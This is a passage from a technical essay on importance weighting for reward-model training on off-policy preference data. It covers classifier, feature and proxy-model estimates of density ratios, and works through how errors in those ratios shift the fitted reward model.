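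Rhodes and colleagues make each intermediate sample by blending one sample from each end of the chain. For numerical data they take a weighted sum. For discrete data they take some components from one sample and the rest from the other, which for text would mean joining the opening of a response by μ to the ending of a response by π. The switch between the two is noticeable, and neighboring distributions in the chain differ in where it occurs. A classifier that can locate the switch separates them easily, so the chasm may reappear at each step.

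Errors also add up along the chain. If each of ten classifiers is off by 0.3 nats in the same direction, the final ratio is wrong by a factor of 20. Each classifier trains only on samples from two neighboring distributions, but the developer needs all of them to score the same recorded responses. Rhodes and colleagues found no harm from this in their experiments and suggest that sharing parameters between the classifiers helps, though they say the question needs more analysis. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) instead uses multinomial logistic regression to train one classifier to distinguish several distributions at once.

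For text, a more natural division is along the response itself. The developer cuts each recorded response into segments and, at every cut, has π continue the recorded opening for one segment. A classifier then compares π's continuation with the recorded one. Both classes share the same openings, so the odds give the ratio for that segment alone, and the segments' log-ratios add up to that of the response. If 100 tokens have a divergence of 10 nats, ten segments have about 1 nat each, and the best possible accuracy on each segment is 76%. The classifier also trains on the same openings it will have to score.

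The segments need shared openings because if π's segments came after π's own openings, the odds would also include the ratio for the opening. Chen and colleagues warn about this confusion in sequence models. They also report that a related method for simulators was sensitive to local errors and got worse on long sequences. The works above don't test the segment approach on preference data, so its accuracy there is unknown. Another way to narrow the gap is to start from a proxy model and have the classifier estimate only the proxy's error.

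### Ratios of features

The developer can give the classifier a few measurements of the text, such as its length or the scores that other models assign it, instead of the text itself. For a film recommender, *RAG-VisualRec* (2025) fits a logistic regression that separates human-written plot descriptions from synthetic ones by their scores from automatic critics. It then uses the capped odds as weights for the synthetic descriptions. Two descriptions with the same critic scores get the same weight, whatever they describe.

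Write f(y) for the features of a response. The probability that π produces particular feature values is the sum of π(y|x) over all responses that have them, and each π(y|x) equals μ(y|x) · w(y). Dividing by the probability of the same values under μ gives

π(f|x) / μ(f|x) = average of w over μ's responses with features f

A perfect classifier on features therefore returns the average weight of all the responses that look alike to it. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses:

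| Response | μ | π | exact ratio | ratio from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short and polite | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| short and rude | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| long | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 |

Weighting by length gives short and long responses their correct totals under π. But among the short responses, it keeps polite and rude ones equally common, whereas π generates three polite ones for every rude one.

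The feature-level weights give the right average loss if both the reward model's score and the judge's choice depend on the responses only through the features. Pairs with the same features then have the same expected loss, so replacing their weights with their average weight doesn't change the average loss.

Both halves of the condition are needed. If the reward model scores only length but judges also care about politeness, the model has to learn how often judges prefer short responses. That depends on what fraction of short responses are polite, and the weights give the wrong fraction. If judges care only about length but the reward model uses the whole text, a misspecified model may score polite and rude responses differently, and its errors on rude responses would count twice as much as they should.

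When the condition holds, averaging removes variation in the weights that doesn't affect the fit, so the effective sample size cannot fall. Experiments are needed to show whether this makes estimated weights better than exact weights in practice.

A reward model typically computes its score from the activations of its last hidden layer, so a ratio on those activations satisfies the reward model's half of the condition as long as the earlier layers stay fixed. It may not satisfy the judge's half, because people may react to something that the activations don't record. If training changes the earlier layers, the features change too, which is one reason to alternate the two steps as Kumagai and colleagues do. An invertible transformation of the text would leave the ratio unchanged, but features rarely preserve enough information to recover the text.

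Leaving some features out of the classifier can help. Dockès and colleagues advise against weighting by a variable that predicts the source but is unrelated to the outcome, since it adds variance without removing bias. Curly quotation marks, for example, may almost perfectly separate one source from another. If neither the judges nor the reward model responds to them, withholding them from the classifier makes the ratio easier to estimate and may avoid the chasm.

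Low-dimensional weights can still greatly reduce the effective sample size. Dockès and colleagues trained models to predict smoking from health records, with 90% of the training sample from the youngest fifth of participants and 10% from the oldest fifth, and tested them on a sample with the proportions reversed. The correct weights are 9 for an old participant and 1/9 for a young one, which leave an effective sample size of about 12% of the actual one. Reweighting improved a simple linear model, which couldn't fit both age groups at once, but made a flexible model worse, because that model already fitted both groups and reweighting only shrank its effective sample.

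## Replacing the unknown source with a proxy language model

A developer who has μ's responses but not its probabilities can also compute the weight as in the exact case, with another language model q, the proxy, in the denominator:

log w ≈ log π(y1|x) − log q(y1|x) + log π(y2|x) − log q(y2|x)

When π has moved far from the source μ, a classifier saturates and even the order of its ratios becomes unreliable. A proxy q still gives every response a definite log-probability, so the developer has weights to flatten. But the log weight now includes the whole difference between log μ and log q, and the developer can't tell from the calculation how large that difference is.

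### Fitting or choosing the proxy

The usual way to make a proxy is to fine-tune a language model on the recorded responses, ignoring the judges' labels. Training minimizes the average of −log q(y|x). With unlimited data, this average equals the entropy of μ (the average of −log μ(y|x)) plus the KL divergence from μ to q. The entropy doesn't depend on q, so training makes the divergence as small as the model allows. Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, use the same identity to estimate how likely a person would be to write a given reference text.

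A fitted proxy partly makes up for missing records of how μ generated its responses. If μ sampled at temperature 0.7 or followed a hidden instruction to be brief, the recorded responses reflect this, and q learns probabilities for text written that way. The developer then uses q to score the responses at temperature 1 and without the instruction. If q starts from the same base model as π, they share a tokenizer and can score the same token ids. However, q gives some probability to tokens that μ's top-p sampling discarded, so the developer can't use q to identify which of π's responses μ could never have written.

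An existing open model, such as one from the same family as μ, needs no fitting, but more data doesn't bring it closer to μ. The developer can choose between two candidates by comparing their average log-probabilities on the recorded responses, because the entropy of μ is the same for both and cancels. If one candidate averages −1.02 nats per token and the other −1.05, the second is 0.03 nats per token further from μ, or 6 nats over 200 tokens. The comparison doesn't show how close the better candidate is to μ, because the entropy is unknown.

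### Leaving out the denominator

Every variant of WPO omits the denominator and so treats the source as uniform. Ackermann and colleagues accept this as possibly reasonable for a developer without access to μ. A uniform source would be a very poor proxy, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it gives every token a log-probability of −10.8, while the tokens a language model generates typically average around −1 or higher. A developer without access to μ still has responses from it, and a model fitted to them should be a much closer proxy.

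Weighting by π alone is wrong even before training has changed π. Suppose π is still identical to μ, which answers a prompt half the time with one of ten stock phrases and half the time with one of a million longer texts, all equally likely within their group. Every correct weight is then 1, but weighting by π alone gives each stock phrase 100,000 times the weight of each longer text.

*WPO* justifies its weights with a thought experiment in which the developer samples pairs from π and keeps those that are in the dataset. Each recorded pair then appears in proportion to π(y1|x) π(y2|x). This is correct for a fixed dataset, but the dataset is itself sampled from μ, so it contains more of the kinds of responses that μ generates often. The kept pairs therefore follow the product of the two models' probabilities instead of π's alone.

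In practice, WPO uses the average log-probability per token and then adjusts it, because π's own responses would otherwise get unequal weights. The default adjustment divides each token's probability by the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens, which is the average probability of a token drawn from π. If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the sum is 0.46 and the adjusted values are 1.30, 0.65 and 0.22. If every position has these probabilities, the geometric mean of the adjusted values over a long response from π is close to 0.89, so π's responses get nearly equal weights. The adjustment uses only π, so it adds no information about μ.

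The weights nevertheless helped in WPO's own tests. The training data were 63,000 pairs written by other models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2. The main measure was the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4-turbo on 805 instructions, averaged over five seeds. It rose from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4% with WPO for Mistral 7B, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama 3 8B. Scores on a second benchmark, MT-bench, hardly changed. Giving less weight to text that π is unlikely to produce may be useful even when the weights don't estimate the loss on π's pairs. DPO trains the language model directly, so the gain may not carry over to a separate reward model.

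Pang and He drop the denominator for a different reason. They train text generators on human-written references whose source they don't know. They mention fitting a model of the source as one option, but instead treat the dataset itself as the source, giving each of its N references probability 1/N and every other text probability zero. The denominator is then constant.

One of Pang and He's variants gives every reference the same reward, so it differs from ordinary training only in the weights. On a question-writing task, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with the references, was 14.96, against 14.23 for ordinary training. Adding an estimated reward raised the score to 16.10, so most of the gain came from the reward. With the weights alone, perplexity on held-out references rose from 29 to 111. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token in nats, so the model predicted human-written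 text much less well. Weighting by π favors text that π already assigns high probability, which suits their aim of generating only good text, but a reward model needs the right proportions of different kinds of text.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, set the denominator to 1 for every token. They mix solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, into the reinforcement learning of a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Setting the denominator to 1 avoids recomputing DeepSeek-R1's probabilities and dealing with the mismatch between the two models' tokenizers. It amounts to assuming that DeepSeek-R1 could have written only the recorded solution, but the error is small at positions where DeepSeek-R1 was nearly certain of the recorded token.

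With this denominator, the model learned mostly from tokens it already considered likely, and its outputs quickly lost variety. Yan and colleagues therefore replaced the ratio r by r/(r + 0.1). The weight on a token's gradient then changes as follows:

| Probability under π | weight with denominator 1 | weight after reshaping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

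A token with a probability of 0.01 now counts about as much as one with 0.9. The complete method beat earlier ones by an average of 6.4 points on six mathematics benchmarks, but its weights had become a training heuristic and no longer corrected for the source.

### How token errors add up

The error in the log-weight of a response is the sum of its token errors:

Σ [log μ(yₜ) − log q(yₜ)]

When a proxy model q replaces the unknown source μ, the average error in the log weight over μ's responses is the KL divergence from μ to q. This is never negative, so the log weights are too large on average unless q matches μ. An average error of 0.02 nats per token over a pair totaling 200 tokens adds up to 4 nats, which changes the weight by a factor of about 55.

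A factor shared by all pairs would do no harm, but a pair of 300 tokens gains a factor of 55 over a pair of 100. The errors also vary between pairs of the same length. Under the normal approximation used earlier, their variance is twice the divergence. The next table assumes that π is still identical to μ, so that all correct weights are 1 and any spread comes from the proxy:

| Average error per token | average for 200 tokens | standard deviation | effective share of the pairs |
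|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 nats | 0.2 nats | 0.6 nats | 67% |
| 0.005 nats | 1 nat | 1.4 nats | 13.5% |
| 0.02 nats | 4 nats | 2.8 nats | 0.03% |

In the last row the proxy alone wastes almost the whole dataset, before π has moved at all.

These figures assume that token errors are independent. Chen and colleagues warn that the error in a sum of log-ratios may grow faster than the square root of the length, because a misspecified model can err in the same direction at every step. For example, a proxy that assigns slightly too little probability to a source's usual style does so throughout a response.

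Proxy error is less harmful when the proxy q lies partway between μ and π. This may happen when q starts from π's base model and fine-tuning doesn't remove all of the base model's tendencies. If q is proportional to μ^(1−s) · π^s, then π/q is proportional to (π/μ)^(1−s), which is the exact ratio flattened with η = 1 − s. The constant can differ between prompts, so π/q matches the flattened ratio only within a prompt, and the developer doesn't know s.

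Liu, Raghu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, derive a worst-case bound for the same problem in reinforcement learning. Off-policy evaluation estimates how much reward a new policy would collect, using records of an older policy called the behavior policy. If the developer doesn't know the behavior policy's probabilities and fits a model of them, and the fitted probabilities are never off by more than a fraction δ, then the estimate over H steps is off by at most a fraction

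max{ (1/(1−δ))^H − 1, 1 − (1/(1+δ))^H }

With δ = 0.02, the estimate can be 35% too large after 15 steps and 57 times too large after 200. The argument requires only that rewards are not negative, so it also applies to the weighted loss of a fixed reward model, where H is the number of tokens in the pair.

They show with an example that exponential growth can occur. An agent goes left or right at each of H steps and earns a reward of 1 only if it goes left every time. The old policy chooses at random and the new one always goes left, so the correct value is 1. If the fitted model of the old policy gives left a probability of (1 − δ)/2 instead of 1/2 along that path, the estimate averages (1 − δ)^(−H), which is 4.9 for δ = 0.1 and H = 15.

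The bound is not very useful for language models because it requires a small relative error on every possible token. A proxy that gives a rare token a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.001 has δ = 1, which makes the bound infinite. Real errors also partly cancel, while the errors in the example all point the same way.

Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, measured typical errors in a simulation where an agent moved around a map for 15 steps, with five possible actions at each. They estimated the old policy from the most similar recorded situations and varied the quality of that estimate. An average error of 0.06 in the probability of the chosen action could change the estimated value by more than 50%.

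They then modeled the treatment of sepsis patients, with 25 dose combinations as the actions, and compared a neural network with the same kind of nearest-neighbor method. The network was often overconfident. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average distance from the reference probabilities was 0.21 for the mildest cases and 0.43 for the most severe, versus 0.13 and 0.20 for the nearest-neighbor method. The comparison is biased toward the nearest-neighbor method because the reference probabilities also came from averaging over similar patients.

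The estimated values provide stronger evidence. Raghu and colleagues compared them with the average outcomes of patients treated under the policy in question. When they split the patients at random, the mean squared error was 4.04 with the network and 2.48 with nearest neighbors. When they split the patients by treatment, it was 4.65 with the network and 2.04 with nearest neighbors. The two methods did equally well when they added a separate model of future rewards to reduce the variance, because most of the error then came from that model.

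Fitting a language-model proxy is easier in some ways than fitting a model to a few hospital records. There is far more training data per parameter of interest, and when μ is itself a language model, q can have a similar form. But a pair can have hundreds of steps instead of 15.

Correcting the weights after fitting them can remove much of the error. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that cross-calibrated weights gave a lower average error in the estimated value than uncalibrated weights fitted on the full training sample. The error fell from 2.99 to 0.71 on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded control tasks, and from 0.176 to 0.110 on a simple pole-balancing task. These methods estimate one ratio for each situation and action instead of multiplying ratios along a sequence, so the gains may differ for text.

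### Fitting on one part and scoring another

A proxy that has memorized the recorded responses gives them more probability than μ did, which raises their denominators and lowers their weights. Suppose a fitted proxy averages −0.95 nats per token on its training responses and −1.02 on similar responses it hasn't trained on. Over a pair of responses totaling 200 tokens, that gap of 0.07 nats per token lowers the log weight by 14 nats, which divides the weight by 1.2 million.

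The responses a model memorizes most strongly tend to be those that appear several times in the data and those it trained on last. Their weights therefore fall the most, for reasons unrelated to π or μ.

In the extreme case where each prompt has one pair of different responses and the model can fit any distribution, the best fit gives each response a probability of 1/2. The denominator is then 1/4 for every pair, so the weight is π(y1|x) π(y2|x) up to a constant factor. Training a proxy for too long on the data it will score therefore moves the weights toward those obtained by omitting the denominator.

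The developer can fix this by splitting the data by prompt, as for the classifier. A proxy fine-tuned on four of five parts scores the fifth, and the developer repeats this until every pair has a score from a proxy that didn't train on it. Near-duplicate prompts should stay in the same part. Liu and colleagues' bound also assumes that the data used to fit the policy are separate from the data being weighted. The five proxies have slightly different errors, so the developer should rescale the weights within each part to the same average.

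Splitting the data doesn't help if the base model memorized the responses during pretraining, as it may well have with public text such as the Reddit summaries in TL;DR. If π comes from the same base model, the numerator is probably inflated along with the denominator, so part of the error cancels. The numerator needs a separate check if π has been fine-tuned on the recorded responses.

Fitting and scoring a model on the same data can work if the model is simple enough, and the estimated denominator can even work better than the true one, but a language model with billions of parameters is not simple enough for this.

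### Correcting the proxy with a classifier

A proxy and a classifier can share the work. For any model q that the developer can run,

π(y|x) / μ(y|x) = [π(y|x) / q(y|x)] · [q(y|x) / μ(y|x)]

The developer computes the first ratio exactly and estimates only the second, with a classifier that separates q's responses from the recorded ones. If c(y) is the classifier's log-odds that q wrote the response, after equal numbers of training examples from each source, then

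log w(y) = log π(y|x) − log q(y|x) + c(y)

In the first worked example, y1 had log-probabilities of −42.0 under π and −44.5 under μ, so the correct log-ratio is 2.5. If a proxy q gave y1 a log-probability of −46.0, the log-ratio would be 4.0. A perfect classifier would put the probability that q rather than μ wrote y1 at 0.18. Adding the corresponding log-odds of −1.5 to 4.0 gives the correct 2.5. A classifier that returned 0.25 instead would give 2.9, which still removes most of the proxy's error.

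As long as q is close to μ, this arrangement avoids the density chasm however far π moves, because the classifier never has to compare π with μ. When reinforcement learning changes π, the developer only has to rescore the recorded responses with the new π and can keep q and c, whereas a direct classifier would need retraining on new samples.

If the developer fits q to the data, the classifier must train on recorded responses that q didn't train on, and neither model can have trained on the pairs to be weighted. If the data is split into five parts, the developer can use three to fit q, one to train the classifier and one for scoring, then rotate the parts. If q is an existing open model, it needs no fitting, so four parts can go to the classifier.

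*Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* (2019) uses a classifier in this way to correct the bias of any fixed generative model. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, apply the idea to language models. They multiply a fixed language model's probability for a text by e^(−E), where the energy E is the output of a second network, and divide by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to 1. They train E as a classifier between human text and samples from the language model. They show that the product equals the distribution of human text if the data is unlimited, the network is flexible enough, and the language model can produce every text that people can. The energy is then exactly the correction c. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020) trains its energy in the same way, against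 a fixed pretrained model.

Deng and colleagues tested this on news articles, giving each model 120 tokens of context and scoring the next 40. The last column converts the gain in perplexity into nats over the 40 tokens:

| Model | parameters | test perplexity | gain over the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| base language model, 24 layers | 203 million | 14.89 | – |
| larger language model | 408 million | 13.92 | 2.7 nats |
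| base model with energy network | 406 million | 12.38–12.42 | 7.3–7.4 nats |
| base model with larger, pretrained energy network | 558 million | 12.10–12.16 | 8.1–8.3 nats |

At about the same total size, the correction gained far more than a larger language model did. The gain also shows how wrong a fitted proxy can be. The corrected model's KL divergence from the human text can't be negative, so the base model's must be at least as large as the gain, or about 8 nats. That is 0.2 nats per token, ten times the error in the worst row of the earlier table. Base models have improved a lot since 2020, and machine-written responses are probably easier to model than news, so the divergence for a proxy today should be lower.

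The perplexities depend on an estimate of Z from 100,000 samples. The estimates agreed closely with the exact value at the last of the 40 positions, where Deng and colleagues could compute it by trying every possible token. The correction was incomplete. With an uncorrected base model as the scorer, the average log-probabilities of human text and of the model's own samples differed by 21.64, and in the same comparison for a corrected model they differed by 6.20.

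For preference data, Z matters because it can differ between prompts. If q·e^(−c) sums to 1.5 for one prompt and to 1 for another, leaving out Z makes the weights of both of the first prompt's responses too small by a factor of 1.5. The developer can estimate Z for each prompt by averaging e^(−c) over a few responses sampled from q, then add log Z to each response's log-weight.

Deng and colleagues note that if the base model is poor, the classifier only has to detect obvious flaws in the machine text, so it learns little about the human text. An unsuitable q therefore brings back the density chasm. *Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation* (2024) states the same requirement, that the model supplying the negative examples must be close to the data. It uses an energy function to correct a diffusion model, which fills in many tokens at once and doesn't fully capture the dependencies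 between them. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) uses importance sampling to derive a small module that corrects a larger model's output toward preferred responses. Both papers correct what a model generates, but the same ratio can also be used to weight preference pairs.

That application can also handle pairs whose two responses depend on each other, if the classifier takes both responses as input. In the earlier example of terse and polished texts, 25% of pairs would contain two polished responses under a proxy fitted to single responses, so such a pair would get a weight of 3.24. Only 9% of the recorded pairs are of this kind, so a perfect pair classifier would return odds of 25 to 9. Multiplying 3.24 by 25/9 gives the correct weight of 9.

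## How errors in the ratios change the fitted reward model

A classifier or a proxy gives the developer an estimated weight ŵ in place of the exact weight w. The developer uses the weights only to fit the reward model, so an error in them matters only if it changes the fit. Many errors, including some very large ones, do not change it.

### The shift in the parameters

Let θ stand for the reward model's parameters and E for an average over pairs from the generating model. With unlimited data and exact weights, the fit θw minimizes E[w ℓ(θ)], so the weighted gradient is zero there:

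E[w ∇ℓ(θw)] = 0

With estimated weights, the fit θŵ satisfies E[ŵ ∇ℓ(θŵ)] = 0 instead. If the two fits are close, a first-order expansion around θw gives

E[ŵ ∇ℓ(θw)] + E[ŵ ∇²ℓ(θw)] · (θŵ − θw) ≈ 0

Subtracting E[w ∇ℓ(θw)], which is zero, turns the first term into E[(ŵ − w) ∇ℓ(θw)]. Replacing ŵ with w in the second term makes only a second-order difference and leaves the Hessian H = E[w ∇²ℓ(θw)], the matrix of second derivatives of the correctly weighted loss. Solving for the shift gives

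θŵ − θw ≈ −H⁻¹ E[(ŵ − w) ∇ℓ(θw)]

At θw, the correctly weighted gradients of the pairs' losses sum to zero, and errors in the weights can make the sum nonzero. The average in the formula is the net gradient that these errors create, and H describes how steeply the loss rises around its minimum. The more steeply it rises, the less a given net gradient moves the parameters.

For the Bradley–Terry loss, let c be 1 if the judge chose y1 and 0 if the judge chose y2, and let p be the reward model's probability that y1 wins. Then

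∇ℓ = −(c − p) · (∇R(x, y1) − ∇R(x, y2))

If the weight depends only on the texts, averaging over the judge's choice replaces c with P, the true probability that the judge prefers y1. A pair's contribution to the shift is then the product of the error in its weight, the misfit P − p, and the difference in reward gradients, so even a large weight error contributes nothing if the reward model describes the pair correctly.

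### Which errors cancel

If ŵ = k · w for every pair, the average in the formula is (k − 1) times zero, so the two fits are identical. This stops being true if the developer adds an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, because multiplying every weight by k then has the same effect as dividing the penalty by k. Multiplying the weights by k also acts like a change of learning rate, so it is sensible to rescale them to an average of 1 before training.

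An error that depends only on the prompt changes how much each prompt counts in the fit, but keeps the pairs for any one prompt in the right proportions. For example, suppose the proxy correction leaves out the normalizer Z, which was 1.5 for the first prompt and 1 for the second in the earlier example. Each pair for the first prompt then gets 1/1.5², or 44%, of its proper weight. A reward model that could fit every prompt separately would be unaffected, while one that shares parameters across prompts loses some accuracy on the underweighted ones.

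Errors that depend on the responses do not bias a correctly specified reward model. In such a model P equals p for every pair, so the average is zero whatever the errors are. The absence of bias is also exact, because the true parameters minimize the loss under any positive weights that depend only on the prompt and the responses. The errors do make the fit noisier. If all the correct weights are equal and the log-errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the fitted parameters is e times as large, as if the developer had discarded 63% of the pairs.

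Errors that depend on the judge's choice bias even a correctly specified model. Suppose that for some kind of pair, the longer response wins with probability P, and the weight is k₁ when it wins and k₀ when it loses. The fitted probability is then k₁P / (k₁P + k₀(1 − P)), which shifts the logit by log(k₁/k₀). If judges are evenly split and the weights are 20% too high whenever the longer response wins, the fitted probability that it wins is 54.5% instead of 50%.

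In *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, Liu and Tao (2014) use weights to change the fitted win rate and so undo random label errors. Suppose 10% of the labels are flipped in each direction and y1 wins 74% of the recorded comparisons of a given kind. Its win rate without label errors must be (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 80%. Weighting the recorded wins of y1 by 0.80/0.74 and its losses by 0.20/0.26 recovers that rate from the corrupted labels. The weights depend on the flip rates and the recorded win rates, and Liu and Tao estimate both from the noisy data.

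A developer can introduce the same dependence by accident. Suppose the developer trains the proxy only on the preferred responses, then uses it to score the same pairs. As in the earlier example, the proxy overestimates the log-probability of memorized text by 0.07 nats per token. If the two responses have 150 and 50 tokens, the log-weight is too low by 10.5 nats when the long one won and by 3.5 when the short one won. The fitted logit for such pairs falls by 7, so a long response that judges prefer 80% of the time appears to win 0.4% of the time. A proxy trained on both responses would make the same error whichever of them won.

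Even exact ratios don't help if the judges have changed. When Enabe and Provasi tested their error guarantee on real data, it failed in one case, and how well it held on each split varied with the size of the shift in the labels.

### An example with two types of pair

Type A pairs make up 80% of the recorded data but 20% of the pairs that π would produce. The rest are type B. Judges prefer the longer response in 80% of type A pairs and 40% of type B pairs. Type A might be factual questions, where detail helps, and type B casual conversation, where it often doesn't. The exact weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for A and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for B.

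The reward model has one parameter, b, the logit of the probability that the longer response wins, and uses it for both types. At the best fit, the predicted probability equals the weighted average win rate. With exact weights, type A has a total weight of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 and type B has 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the average is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48. The fitted b is therefore log(0.48/0.52) = −0.080.

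Suppose a classifier saturates on type B and returns a weight of 2 instead of 4. Type B's total weight falls to 0.4, the average becomes (0.16 + 0.16) / 0.6 = 0.533, and the logit is 0.134.

| Weights | A | B | B's share of the total weight | fitted win rate of the longer response | fitted logit b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 20% | 72% | 0.944 |
| exact | 0.25 | 4 | 80% | 48% | −0.080 |
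| saturated | 0.25 | 2 | 67% | 53.3% | 0.134 |

The saturated weights remove about 80% of the error in the logit, but the result has the wrong sign. In reinforcement learning, a positive b rewards π for writing longer responses, and a negative b rewards shorter ones. Any weight for B below 3 gives the wrong sign, so underestimating its log-ratio by 0.29 nats is enough to cause this. The example is sensitive because the correct logit is close to zero. If judges preferred the longer response in only 10% of type B pairs, the same saturation would leave the sign correct.

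The parameter-shift formula predicts this change well if the weights are rescaled to average 1, which makes the saturated weights 0.417 and 3.33. At the correct fit p is 0.48, so type A contributes 0.8 × 0.167 × −(0.8 − 0.48) = −0.0427 to the average and type B contributes 0.2 × (−0.667) × −(0.4 − 0.48) = −0.0107. The Hessian is 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.2496, so the predicted shift is 0.0533 / 0.2496 = 0.214, which matches the actual shift to three decimals. Without the rescaling, the formula gives 0.128, because the saturated weights have a lower total, which flattens the loss.

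With one parameter per type, the model fits 1.386 for A and −0.405 for B, the logits of 0.8 and 0.4. The fit is the same with exact weights, saturated weights, no weights or any other positive weights. The data have not changed, so only the reward model determines whether the error in the ratio matters here.

Real reward models lie in between. A network with billions of parameters can tell factual questions from casual ones, but it has to give each response a single score. If judges' preferences are circular, no set of scores can match them on every pair, however many parameters the network has, and the fit still depends on the weights.

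### Flattening the estimated weights

Suppose the estimated log-ratio is log w + e, where e is the error. Raising the weight to the power η gives

log ŵ^η = η · log w + η · e

so flattening multiplies the error by η. With η = 0.13, the 8.9-nat gap from 8-bit sampling changes a weight by a factor of 3.2 instead of 7,300. If the errors vary from pair to pair, their variance falls by η².

Flattening shrinks the true log-ratio by the same factor as the error, so the relative error stays the same. It reduces the damage from errors by moving the fit back toward the unweighted one. In the two-type example, η = 0.5 turns the exact weights into 0.5 and 2, which gives a fitted logit of 0.405, and the saturated weights into 0.5 and 1.41, which gives 0.551. The gap between the two fits narrows from 0.214 to 0.145, but both fits are now further from the correct −0.080. With unlimited data, the developer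 would do better to use the saturated weights unflattened. Flattening is worthwhile if the dataset is too small for the raw weights, or if the errors are large and erratic.

### A bound on the excess loss

The parameter-shift formula is an approximation for small shifts. A bound on the loss holds for errors of any size. Write L_w(θ) for E[w ℓ(θ)], the loss on π's pairs, and L_ŵ(θ) for the loss with estimated weights, and let every loss lie between 0 and C. The excess loss from using ŵ splits into three differences:

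L_w(θŵ) − L_w(θw) = [L_w(θŵ) − L_ŵ(θŵ)] + [L_ŵ(θŵ) − L_ŵ(θw)] + [L_ŵ(θw) − L_w(θw)]

The middle one is never positive, because θŵ minimizes L_ŵ. Each of the other two compares the same reward model under two sets of weights, so it is the average of (ŵ − w) times a loss, up to sign, and can't exceed C · E|ŵ − w|. Therefore

L_w(θŵ) − L_w(θw) ≤ 2C · E|ŵ − w|

Enabe and Provasi prove the step for a single model, along with a version for unbounded losses that uses root-mean-square errors instead. *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) covers the special case in which the developer misjudges the share of positive examples in the target. If the guess is off by at most ζ, the classification error of any fixed classifier changes by at most 2ζ. The general bound does not need its factor of 2, because the first and third differences sum to the average of (w − ŵ) times the difference between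 two losses, and that difference is never larger than C.

In the two-type example, E|ŵ − w| is 0.267 after rescaling. If b stays between −1.386 and 1.386, the largest loss is 1.61, so the bound is 0.86. The actual excess loss is 0.006. The bound is larger because it assumes every error in the weights pushes the loss in the worst direction. The saturated fit still has the wrong sign, so the small excess loss doesn't mean the fit is harmless.

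For text, even small per-token errors can make the bound useless. With weights that average 1, the excess loss can't exceed C, so the bound is uninformative once E|ŵ − w| reaches 0.5. Suppose the log-errors are normal with standard deviation s and unrelated to the true weights. After rescaling, E|ŵ − w| is 2(2Φ(s/2) − 1), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If a proxy is wrong by an average of 0.001 nats per token over a 200-token pair, s is 0.63 and E|ŵ − w| is 0.496. At 0.005 nats per token, E|ŵ − w| is 1.04. A developer can't rely on the bound even with a proxy this good, though the fit may still be fine.

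Ackermann and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers a different error, the one that comes from having only N pairs. It assumes exact weights between 0 and W. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess loss is then at most

4W · ℜ_N + W · C · √((2/N) · log(2/δ))

ℜ_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the chosen class of reward models can fit random labels on N pairs. Both terms shrink as N grows. For the paper's 278,496 pairs and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.0051 · W · C, which exceeds C when W is above 194. Exact ratios on pairs of 200 tokens easily exceed 194. The flattened weights in the paper's language experiments satisfy the limit on W but are no longer exact, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them.

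If the developer estimates the weights on separate data and caps them at W, the total excess loss is at most 2C · E|ŵ − w| plus the two terms of Theorem 1. More preference pairs reduce the two terms from the theorem but not the error in the ratio. A cap lowers W but increases E|ŵ − w|, which is the usual tradeoff between variance and bias.

Ackermann and colleagues also argue that unweighted fitting stays worse than weighted fitting even with unlimited data, because their upper bound on the gap between the two doesn't fall to zero. A nonzero upper bound doesn't show that the gap is nonzero, and in the example the gap is zero when the model has one parameter per type. Their conclusion depends on misspecification, which they assume elsewhere in the paper.

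### Theory for estimated weights

Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, ask how much worse a model gets when it trains with estimated weights instead of perfect ones. They treat the weights on a training set as a probability distribution over its examples. A learning algorithm is distributionally stable if a small change in that distribution changes the loss on any example by only a small amount. They prove this for kernel methods with an L2 penalty: the test error changes by at most

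(σ²κ² / 2λ) · (sum of the absolute changes in the weights)

where λ is the strength of the penalty, σ limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction, and κ² is the largest value of the kernel. A stronger penalty makes the model less sensitive to errors in the weights. It also moves the model further from its best fit, which the bound doesn't count.

Dropping one of m equally weighted examples changes the weights by 2/m in this measure. The saturated weights in the two-type example differ from the exact ones by 0.267, as much as dropping 13% of an unweighted dataset. Dropping 13% of the pairs at random would hardly change the fit, while the saturation reverses its sign. The bound is the same for both changes because it depends only on their size.

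They then bound the error of two estimators. The first groups the examples into clusters and counts how often each cluster appears in the biased sample and in the full one. Its error shrinks roughly as 1/√n₀, where n₀ is the number of examples in the rarest cluster, and the bound grows with the square of the largest weight. Whole responses almost never repeat, so without clusters n₀ would be 1 and the bound would not improve with more data. The second, kernel mean matching, chooses weights that make the average features of the biased sample match those of the target. Its bound grows only linearly with the largest weight, but also depends on how close the kernel matrix is to being singular.

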